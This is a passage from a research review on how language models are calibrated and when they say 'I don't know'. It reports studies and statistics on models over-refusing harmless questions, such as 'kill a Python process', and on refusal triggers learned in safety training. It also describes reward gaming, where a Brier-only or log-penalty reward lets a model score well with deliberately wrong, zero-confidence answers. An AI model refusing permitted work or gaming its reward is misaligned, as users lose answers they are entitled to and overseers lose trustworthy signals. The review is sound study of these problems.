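| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 → 0.054 | 0.067 | 0.133 → 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 → 0.065 | 0.080 | 0.132 → 0.042 |

Accuracy rose slightly in every model, and judges rated the models' general answers about as highly as before. Supervised fine-tuning probably corrects overconfidence here instead of causing it because the training questions closely resemble the test questions.

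Xiao and colleagues call poor calibration a universal effect of preference training, but they chose these four models for their notably poor calibration. They left out Meta's own tuned Llama-3.1-8B because it was already decently calibrated in their tests. Their results also cover only multiple-choice exams. On an open question about an obscure person, the model has no list of options to assign probabilities to, and training on 3,000 exam questions may teach it little about when its recall of such people is unreliable.

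### When "I don't know" scores zero

Confident answers may also come from the tests that developers want their models to pass. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* first argues that a well-calibrated base model must make some errors about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. The proportion of training facts that appear exactly once helps estimate how many others never appeared, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could avoid these errors by teaching the model to abstain, but most grading discourages that.

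Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p for answering and 0 for abstaining. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even when the model guesses a birthday at random and p is 1/365. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks, nine of which graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, used a rubric that could give partial credit for admitting ignorance.

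A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If each wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)k,

which is positive only when p > k/(1 + k). To make a model answer only above a chosen confidence t, the test should therefore set k = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right then expects to lose 0.6 points by answering, while one with an 80% chance expects to gain 0.2. The paper itself prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but that would make answering worthwhile above 67%.

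The paper recommends stating the penalty in each question's instructions, so that one model can adapt to different stakes. An examiner can then vary t and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), again argues that accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing. It calls tests that state the penalty "open rubric" evaluations, and proposes open-rubric versions of existing benchmarks.

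Some tests already separate errors from abstentions. The AA-Omniscience benchmark, for example, gives a hallucination rate as well as an accuracy score (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). But OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that a few extra tests are not enough while the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses.

The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows what a model would do if training maximised its test score. The survey of benchmarks does not measure how much benchmark grading influences training, and the paper does not compare models trained under different rubrics. The penalty also works only if a model can estimate its own accuracy fairly well. GPT-4o mini was very overconfident about rare PopQA facts, so a stated threshold of 50% would not have prevented many of its wrong answers.

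### Right-or-wrong rewards in training

The same grading can raise confidence directly when developers use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model assigns one name a 40% chance of being right and two others 30% each, and these probabilities are accurate. It will be right 34% of the time if it samples names in those proportions (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), but 40% of the time if it always gives the first name. A reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one therefore favours putting all the probability on the first name, even though that name is probably wrong. The model's confidence would then be near 100%, whether measured by word probability or by agreement among samples.

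This may explain why Tülu 3's confident errors kept rising in its last stage, which used rewards of this kind. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, reports more complicated results for three Qwen3 models. The 8-billion-parameter model started with an accuracy of 80.5% and an ECE of 0.168 on common-sense questions. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards raised its accuracy to 83.8% and reduced its ECE to 0.148, while supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 81.3% and reduced its ECE to 0.060. The overconfidence was already there before the reinforcement learning, which failed to remove it.

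Yaldiz and colleagues traced the problem to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. When they swapped in reasoning that led to a different answer, the model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, usually with a probability still close to 1. The final word-piece only repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability is a poor guide to whether the conclusion is true. More than 94% of sampled answers had a final probability above 0.99, so reinforcement learning had almost no cautious examples to reward.

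They therefore added a separate loss on the final piece, which trains the model towards full confidence when its answer is right and towards equal probabilities for all the options when it is wrong. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this lowered ECE from 0.148 to 0.106 but also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The loss requires a fixed list of options, so it does not transfer directly to questions about names or dates.

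### Rewarding accurate confidence

Stated confidence is easier to train on open questions. *Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards* (RLCR), a method by Damani and colleagues that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, has the model state a confidence c with each answer and subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when c = p, and it then equals p². The model does best by choosing its most likely answer and stating its true chance of being right.

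Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows this in Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters. After training with only the Brier score on mathematics or on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the model had an ECE of about 0.005 and an accuracy of almost zero. Xiao and colleagues saw a milder effect when they trained a model only to reduce ECE. Its accuracy on four-option questions fell to 25%, the level of random guessing.

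The form of the penalty matters most on hard questions. Like the Brier penalty, a logarithmic penalty makes honest confidence the best policy for a given answer, but it grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. If it is subtracted from the reward for correctness, the expected reward is negative whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The model would then do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns a reward of zero. With the Brier penalty, an honest attempt with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p², which is never negative, so even a poor guess about a rare fact is worth making.

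Later methods extend the idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as the figure it gives with its answer. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to give each sentence of a long answer its own confidence score. Supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to score fixed text, whereas reinforcement learning also lets it change the sentence, for instance by leaving out a date it is unsure of.

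These rewards are attractive for rare facts because they give the strongest incentive to correct overconfidence where it is worst. Under RLCR, stating a confidence of c when the true chance of being right is p lowers the expected reward by (c − p)². Stating 90% confidence therefore lowers it by 0.01 on a common fact with an 80% chance of being right, and by 0.64 on a rare fact with a 10% chance.

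It is still unclear whether this works in practice, because Leng, Xiao, Yaldiz and their colleagues did not sort their test questions by rarity. The mix of training questions could easily cancel the advantage. Suppose 95% of them concern common facts that the model gets right 90% of the time, and 5% concern rare facts that it gets right 20% of the time. A model that always stated 86.5% confidence would lose only about 0.02 per question compared with one that stated the correct figure for each group. To teach the difference, a developer would probably have to train the model on many more questions about rare facts than users normally ask, and would need reliable answers to check its responses against.

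## When a model says it does not know but could have answered

Good calibration protects a user only if the user can see the model's confidence or the model declines to answer when its confidence is low. A model that can give a knowledge refusal, in which it says it does not know, may still answer a question wrongly, or it may refuse one it would have got right.

To separate justified refusals from unjustified ones, researchers ask the model the refused questions again and require an answer, because an ordinary test doesn't show what the model would have said. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all, but it refuses 30, including 6 it would have got right.

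| | Would be right | Would be wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 34 | 36 | 70 |
| Refused | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The model's refusal precision is 80%, because 24 of its 30 refusals avoided an error. Its over-refusal rate is 15%, because it withheld 6 of the 40 answers it knew. Of the 70 answers it gave, 36 were wrong. Its precision is only 20 points above the 60% that refusing at random would have achieved. On obscure questions that a model gets wrong 95% of the time, random refusals would have a precision of 95%.

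### Why training on "I don't know" overshoots

R-Tuning, a method from 2023, teaches refusals through supervised fine-tuning. The developer asks the model every question in a training set, keeps the reference answer if the model was right, and replaces it with "I don't know" if the model was wrong.

This can make a model refuse far too often. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which a model lost more than a third of its correct answers on each of two question sets. Its accuracy fell from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

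Zhu and colleagues trace the problem to two conflicts in the training data. One is that similar questions can get opposite labels. For example, a model may correctly name the director of one little-known Serbian film but get the director of another wrong. Its internal representations of the two questions may be almost identical, but it is trained to answer one and refuse the other, and it may end up refusing both. The researchers found many such pairs in the training data. They argue that a tiny change in the representation can turn a right answer into a wrong one, whereas the model's certainty changes smoothly. Sorting questions by certainty as well as correctness should therefore produce fewer contradictory pairs.

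The other conflict is that labels go out of date. During training, a model may become able to answer a question that is still labelled "I don't know". To measure this, Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well, then tested it again. On MMLU, the probability it gave the right option rose for 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 50%. But any rise counted, even from 10% to 11%. On TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer, only about 12% of the poorly answered questions improved. Outdated labels are therefore probably a smaller problem for open factual questions than for exams.

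Their remedy, CRaFT, removes from the refusal examples any question on which the model improved in this trial run. From the remaining questions that the model got wrong, it selects those the model was least certain about and labels them "I don't know". It also keeps the questions that the model got right with the most certainty. This selection tends to leave out confident errors, so the model gets little practice at refusing the questions where a refusal would help most.

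The results for Llama 3 8B show what the remedy achieves.

| | MMLU: right | Wrong | Refused | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary prompt | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0% | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| Original model, told it may refuse | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% |
| Trained in the style of R-Tuning | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
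| Trained with CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

CRaFT reduced errors but did not restore the model's lost right answers. Across two models and four question sets, it produced fewer right answers than the R-Tuning method in seven of eight comparisons. On MMLU, Llama 3's right answers fell by 10.6 points and its wrong answers fell by 12.0 points.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Zhu and colleagues use a score that works out as

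score = right − (R₀/W₀) · wrong,

where R₀ and W₀ are the original model's shares of right and wrong answers. On MMLU, a wrong answer costs about two points, so CRaFT raises the score from 20.4 to 34.0. On Natural Questions, which the original model mostly got wrong, an error costs only 0.68 points. The score is thus most lenient about errors where the model knows least. On a set of rare facts that the original model got right 20% of the time, a wrong answer would cost only a quarter of a point.

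The training mix and the prompt could also explain part of the overshoot. "I don't know" was the answer in four out of five training examples for each refusal-trained model, although the original Llama 3 could answer two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions. That mix may teach a model to refuse too often, however good the labels are. Telling the original model in the prompt that it may refuse lowered its share of correct answers on TriviaQA by 12.9 points, more than half of the 21.4 points lost with R-Tuning.

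### Learning to refuse before learning to answer

Reinforcement learning avoids outdated labels because it scores the model's current responses. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model earned 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and nothing for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected score than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 10%.

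After training, Qwen3-4B gave more right answers on TriviaQA (45.4%, up from 33.7%) and far fewer wrong ones (28.9%, down from 65.9%). The training data included TriviaQA questions, which may have helped. On SimpleQA, a much harder set, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but right answers also fell by a third, from 2.7% to 1.8%. Refusing most SimpleQA questions is still sensible under these rewards, since the original model's answers would have earned less than a refusal.

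Wang and colleagues also saw that a different model, MiMo-7B, became more cautious before it became more accurate. Its share of wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy hardly moved. Accuracy rose clearly only once the errors had levelled off. This makes sense, because the model can reply "I don't know" to any question but needs a different right answer for each one. A developer who stops training early may therefore get a model that is more cautious but no more accurate.

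Qwen3-4B's reported accuracy on biographies rose from 5.0% to 44.2% after training, but most of that gain came from refusals. The trained model refused about 30% of the requests, and the scoring counts a reply with no factual claims as correct.

### The Refusal Index

When a model refuses more often, its precision, over-refusal and number of remaining errors all change, even if it is no better at picking which questions to refuse. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Refusal Index to measure how well a model chooses what to refuse. The index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two probabilities are unrelated.

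Estimating both probabilities directly would take many samples of every question. The researchers instead run two passes. In the first, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, it must answer the questions it refused. This gives the four counts in the table at the start of this section. The researchers then assume that every question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to refuse it and one for its difficulty, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the first score passes a threshold and errs when the second passes another. They find the ρ that best fits the four counts and convert it to a rank correlation:

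Refusal Index = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2).

For the worked example, ρ is about 0.45 and the index about 0.43.

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on SimpleQA. None came close to 1.

| Model | Right | Refused | Right among those answered | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 37% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 50% | 32% | 0.42 |
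| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 41% | 14% | 0.12 |

A model that knows more is not necessarily better at recognising what it doesn't know. Accuracy accounted for only about 24% of the variation in the index, and the researchers found no strong link with model size. The developer mattered more, as both Claude models scored well and both Gemini models scored poorly relative to their accuracy. This suggests that training practices have a large effect. But the estimates are rough. GPT-4.1's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.37, so small differences between models mean little.

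Pan and colleagues used four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. Refusal rates changed greatly, but the index usually changed little. A cautious prompt mostly lowers the threshold for refusing, so the model also refuses more questions that it could have answered.

They also found that five open models chose their refusals less well when the prompt contained documents that contradicted each other or lacked the answer. The index averaged 0.24 and 0.32 in those two cases, compared with 0.48 for questions answered from memory. The researchers suggest that a model needs some partial information about the answer to recognise that it is unsure. If so, the rarest facts may be especially hard to refuse correctly, because the model has hardly any information about them. But the result may not apply to rare facts, since a misleading document may confuse a model in ways that an obscure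 name does not.

### Whether refusals fall on rare facts

Three tuned models rarely abstained when Zong and colleagues gave them PopQA questions with no instruction about refusing. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 99.9% and Llama 3 8B 96%. Between 44% and 68% of their answers were wrong. Badhe and colleagues expect almost the opposite behavior, with tuned models abstaining too readily on obscure questions.

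The models over-refused when the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if uncertain, but to very different degrees. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 53% of the questions it would have got right, and Gemini declined 16%. Llama answered only 0.2% of all the questions.

The researchers' prompt, I-CALM, builds on the one from their calibration test by offering 0.4 points for a refusal and adding five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer still earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so a model that maximised its points would answer only when it had more than a 70% chance of being right. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini refused 64% of the questions it would have got wrong, up from 25% with the earlier prompt. It also refused 19% of the questions it could have answered correctly, up from 4%. Pan and colleagues' formula gives a Refusal Index of about 0.58 before and 0.64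 after, so most of the change came from refusing more often.

Without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 made almost no difference to how GPT-5 mini responded. At 100 points, the model should have answered only when its chance of being right was above 99%, but it still gave 91% of the right answers it could have given, and 42.5% of its answers were wrong. When a refusal earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, refusing was always better, yet the model still gave 68% of the right answers it could have given. Stating a penalty in a test's instructions, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends, may therefore do little unless developers also train models to respond to it.

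Zong and colleagues then compared the most popular third of PopQA with the least popular third. The table gives GPT-4o mini's results with I-CALM. The refusal rates, refusal precision and error rates among answers are calculated from the published figures.

| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong if made to answer | 47% | 80% |
| Questions refused | 38% | 60% |
| Refusals that avoided an error | 73% | 95% |
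| Known answers withheld | 19% | 15% |
| Answers given that were wrong | 32% | 57% |

The model refused questions about rare facts much more often than questions about common ones, but it also lacked the answer much more often. When it could have answered correctly, it refused slightly less often on rare facts than on common ones. More than half of the answers it did give about rare facts were wrong, so its main problem on these questions was refusing too little. Similarly, when the model that Becker and colleagues trained to refuse did so, the refusal was more often mistaken if the subject was better known.

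GPT-5 mini behaved differently. Switching to I-CALM from the version without principles or points for refusing increased the share of known answers it withheld by about 18 percentage points on rare facts and 14 on common ones. The share of errors caught also rose more on rare facts, by 42 percentage points compared with 36 on common ones. Obscurity may therefore have made this model somewhat more cautious than its knowledge justified, but the difference is small and has no published margin of error.

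Another limitation is that the split uses the popularity of the answer, which PopQA records separately from the popularity of the subject. A question asking who directed an obscure film therefore counts as common if the director is famous. Sorting by subject could give a different result, particularly if a model's refusals depend on how familiar the name in the question is.

### Silence about subjects the model may know

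In a test that does sort by subject, Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, prompted models to list every fact they could about a person, place or thing, and to return an empty list if they did not know the subject. They measured popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about the subject. Recall here is the share of facts from Wikipedia and web pages that appeared in the model's list.

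| Statements in Wikidata | GPT-5.4: recall | Claims supported | DeepSeek V3.2: recall | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 24.2% | 75.7% | 26.4% | 51.2% |
| 20 to 49 | 28.5% | 74.5% | 27.7% | 51.0% |
| 50 or more | 38.7% | 79.2% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-5.4 listed fewer of the known facts about obscure subjects than about popular ones, but the facts it did list were almost as accurate. It may have learned less about obscure subjects and listed less as a result, or it may also have left out facts it could have given. Recall alone cannot show which, because the researchers did not press it for the missing facts.

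Other results suggest that models do sometimes withhold answers they could give. Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 subjects with little reasoning, but for only 15 with a lot of reasoning. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while the share of its claims that the sources supported fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. Some of the extra facts may have needed reasoning to retrieve, but Giordano and Razniewski attribute the change mainly to a greater willingness to make claims. Among OpenAI's models, a combined score for recall and precision fell from 0.417 for GPT-5.1 to 0.234 for GPT-5.2, then rose to 0.443 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI is unlikely to have removed that much knowledge and then restored it, so GPT-5.2 was probably just less willing to make claims.

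GPT-5.4 also returned empty lists for 32 of 100 real people, compared with at most 16 of 100 in any other category. The researchers suspect that it abstained deliberately, possibly because of safety training. But it also listed facts about 22 of 100 things that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait". DeepSeek V3.2 did so for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. GPT-5.4's results are consistent with refusals that correspond only loosely to what the model does not know.

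### Refusals in current models

The most widely reported figures for current models come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and counts refusals as zero, on a scale from −100 to 100. The model in the worked example would score 34 − 36 = −2. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In the example, that is 36/(36 + 30), or 55%.

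Different models can lead on accuracy and on hallucination rate. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), which publishes the benchmark, Anthropic's models led the index at launch because they made few wrong guesses, while the scores of OpenAI's and xAI's models depended more on accuracy. In Artificial Analysis's April 2026 results, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy (57%), and a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate (17%).

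The arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) lists hallucination rates from the leaderboard in June: 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. If GPT-5.5's accuracy and hallucination rate come from the same settings, it answered about 57 questions in 100 correctly and 37 wrongly, and declined only 6, so despite its high accuracy it rarely declined questions it could not answer.

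By November, the best rate was much lower. Voss reports 4.2% for Google's then-unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon on an updated version of the benchmark, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the rate is still defined the same way, the model gave wrong answers to at most 2 or 3 questions in 100 and may have declined to answer as many as 53. That would be impressive if the model could not have answered the questions it declined.

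The hallucination rate cannot show whether that is so, because it counts every refusal as a success. Suppose the model in the worked example also refused 10 of the questions it had been answering correctly. Its hallucination rate would improve from 55% to 47%, even though it made the same number of errors and gave 10 fewer right answers. The Omniscience Index would fall from −2 to −12, but it would fall just as far if the model refused those 10 questions because it could no longer answer them. Only a second pass that requires an answer to every refused question can distinguish these cases.

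## Why safety refusals reach harmless questions

A model can also refuse a question it could answer because it treats a harmless question as dangerous. Researchers call this over-refusal or exaggerated safety. For example, if a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a running program, and the model replies that it cannot help with violence, the refusal protects nobody.

Claim C is that safety training causes refusals of harmless questions, and claim D is that a question's obscurity itself makes them more likely. Several research groups have tested C and proposed explanations for it, but researchers have paid much less attention to D.

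### Harmless questions that sound harmful

The Python example comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test set with 250 safe questions of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "coke", while others ask for a definition, mention a historical atrocity or ask about violence in a video game. The set also has 200 unsafe counterparts, which change the safe questions as little as possible, so "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The unsafe questions show whether a model does well on the safe ones only because it answers everything.

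| Model (2023) | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral-7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation. Adding or removing one changed the refusal rates a great deal without changing the model's weights, so safety training is not the only cause of false refusals.

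These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote a longer set of 340 safe questions in the same style for *Beyond Over-Refusal*. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of them and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%, but Qwen2-VL, a model for images and text, refused about 27%.

Writing such questions by hand is slow, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues automated it for *OR-Bench* (2025). A model with few safety restrictions generated 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five harmless requests that other models might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, of which an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49% and Claude 2.1 refused 73%. A harder subset contains roughly 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused.

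Some refusals in the hard subset may be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. In a set of 80,000, that could be 1,440 prompts, which is more than the hard subset contains. Because models refuse harmful prompts more readily than harmless ones, choosing the prompts that several models refused would concentrate the harmful ones in the hard subset.

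### What a model learns from a harmful request

Röttger and colleagues suspected that models had learned crude rules about words. If most safety examples containing "killing" are harmful requests, a model can lower its training loss by treating the word itself as a reason to refuse. The researchers could not check this, because Meta had not released Llama 2's training data.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested a broader version of the idea. Suppose a training example asks for help creating a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers, and the reply is a refusal. The fakery makes the request harmful, but the request also contains "can you help me" and "create a video". The training loss is

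loss = α Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(harmless request, answer),

where ℓ is the loss on one example and α sets the weight of the harmful ones. Nothing in the first sum tells the model which part of the request justified the refusal. It can learn that only from harmless requests in the second sum that also mention making videos. Without them, "create a video" may become a refusal trigger, a pattern that the model treats as a sign that it should refuse.

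To extract the triggers, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request using only those events. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally. If GPT-4o would not answer the rewritten request, they tried again. They then made three more versions, each less like the original. They tested them all on a version of Llama 3 with most of its refusals removed, before and after safety training.

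| Harmless request | Refused before training | After, refusal examples only (α = 1) | After, mixed examples (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, different words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element may be dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Any elements may be dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

This directly tests claim C and supports it. With mixed examples, refusals also became less common as the request moved away from the training data. But rewording a request without changing its content made almost no difference, so the model had learned more than a list of forbidden words. It also refused 45% of even the loosest rewrites, which suggests that it had become too ready to refuse in general.

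The model's internal states show a similar pattern. Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 on refusals and gave it ordinary requests from a chatbot test set called Koala. For each request, they found the extracted triggers with the most similar internal representations. The requests the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the requests it answered were to theirs. This is only a correlation, but it fits the results from rewriting.

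### Training on harmless uses

If the triggers cause the refusals, showing the model how to answer harmless requests that contain them should reduce those refusals. Xue and colleagues turned the triggers into 248 harmless examples with proper answers and compared these with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, using the same harmful examples in both cases.

| Llama 3 | Koala refused | OR-Bench hard refused | School maths refused | Database queries refused | Harmful requests answered |
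|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 5.0% | 16.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 85.7% |
| Refusals plus Alpaca | 57.2% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 99.1% | 1.4% |
| Refusals plus harmless uses | 21.1% | 59.2% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 8.0% |

The 248 matched examples worked much better than the far larger general set, though the model still refused many more harmless requests than before safety training. They also made the model less safe, as it answered 8.0% of the harmful requests instead of 1.4%. When reinforcement learning replaced supervised fine-tuning, the model answered 25.3% of the harmful requests with the matched examples and 8.2% with Alpaca.

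How closely the harmless examples match the harmful ones seems to matter. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from looser rewrites of the triggers, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55–60%, while the share of harmful requests answered fell to about 4%.

### Stock refusals and reasons

Changing the replies can also reduce false refusals, even if the requests stay the same. Many refusals in safety datasets begin with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then give reasons. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two parts. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the replies to the harmful ones. They then measured how many safe XSTest questions and how many harmful MaliciousInstruct requests each model answered.

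| Reply to harmful requests in training | XSTest answered, Llama 3.1 8B | XSTest answered, Mistral-7B | Harmful answered, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answered, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| Reasons, then stock sentence | 60% | 60% | 4% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

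Removing the stock sentence cut Llama's false refusals from 61% to 29%. In one example, a model trained on stock sentences declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while one trained only on reasons gave instructions. Both declined to explain how to blow up a house, the second by pointing out that it was illegal and dangerous.

Safety fell slightly, by 4 percentage points for Llama and 6 for Mistral. On a second set of direct harmful requests, it did not fall for Llama and fell 3 points for Mistral. On four tests that disguise harmful requests, the models trained only on reasons were about as safe as those also trained on the stock sentence.

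The problem with the stock sentence goes beyond its wording. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons in every safety example, Llama answered only 44% of the XSTest questions. It answered 55% when they used 15 different refusal sentences instead of one. A fixed opening probably encourages a model to choose between a safety reply and an ordinary answer at the first word, before writing anything about the request. Reasons that name the requested act would instead make the model use the request's details.

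Kim and Kim also looked for a link between the stock sentence and particular words. They added the sentence only to replies to harmful requests containing a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%. When they chose a different word, it still answered 88% or 90% of them. "Steal" and "drug" showed similar but smaller effects. For "kill" and "money", the word-specific effect was only about 6 percentage points, or three of the 50 test questions.

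This problem may be less common in newer models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 refusals without an explanation were identical, whereas newer models vary their wording and give reasons. Reasoning can also help after training. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a tuned Llama 2 answered 94% of safe XSTest questions when prompted to reflect before replying, up from 86% without the prompt, with no loss of safety.

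### How refusals spread between similar requests

Two further explanations concern what happens to the model's weights. Training on one request changes the replies to others, and Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, estimated how strongly. In their approximation,

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where x is the harmful request in training, x′ is another request and K measures how much a training step on x also changes the model's output for x′. They found that K was high between harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded similar, and that it stayed high throughout safety training. Refusals of both kinds therefore rose together. Ordinary safety training taught the model to refuse without teaching it to tell the two kinds of request apart.

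Lu and colleagues' remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before the usual safety training. This stage uses 500 harmful requests and the 250 safe XSTest questions to train a middle layer to represent requests of the same kind similarly and requests of different kinds differently. They compared this with adding the XSTest questions and their answers directly to the safety training.

| Model | Measure | Ordinary safety training | With XSTest questions added | Contrastive refinement |
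|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | OR-Bench prompts answered | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safe replies to harmful requests | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | OR-Bench prompts answered | 59% | 59% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | Safe replies to harmful requests | 93% | 91% | 91% |

The method reduced Llama 3's knowledge, lowering its accuracy from 45% to 39% on one set of science questions and from 56% to 51% on another. Lu and colleagues expect a slight loss of stored facts because nothing in the contrastive stage explicitly protects them. A developer who uses the method to make a model answer more questions may therefore make some of the answers worse. Rare facts could be lost first, though nobody has checked.

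Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, ask why over-refusal persists even when the training data includes harmless requests with the right answers. For such a request x, they track the model's preference for refusing,

m = log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | x).

A training step on the harmful examples changes this by roughly

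η ḡ · (g_refuse − g_answer),

where η is the learning rate and each g is a gradient, a list of how the loss would change with each weight. The average gradient for the harmful examples is ḡ, and the other two are for refusing x and for answering it. The preference for refusing grows if ḡ is more like g_refuse than g_answer, and Chen and colleagues found that it was. The harmful examples' gradients were also much alike, so their effects added up instead of cancelling out.

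In layer-by-layer plots of Llama 2 7B's internal representations, harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded similar formed visibly separate groups at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more in later layers. The plots compress thousands of dimensions into a few, so groups that overlap in the plots may still be separate in the model.

The proposed remedy removes from the harmless examples' gradients any component in the directions typical of harmful examples, and adds a contrastive loss on the final layer. The table gives the share of held-out prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset that each model answered.

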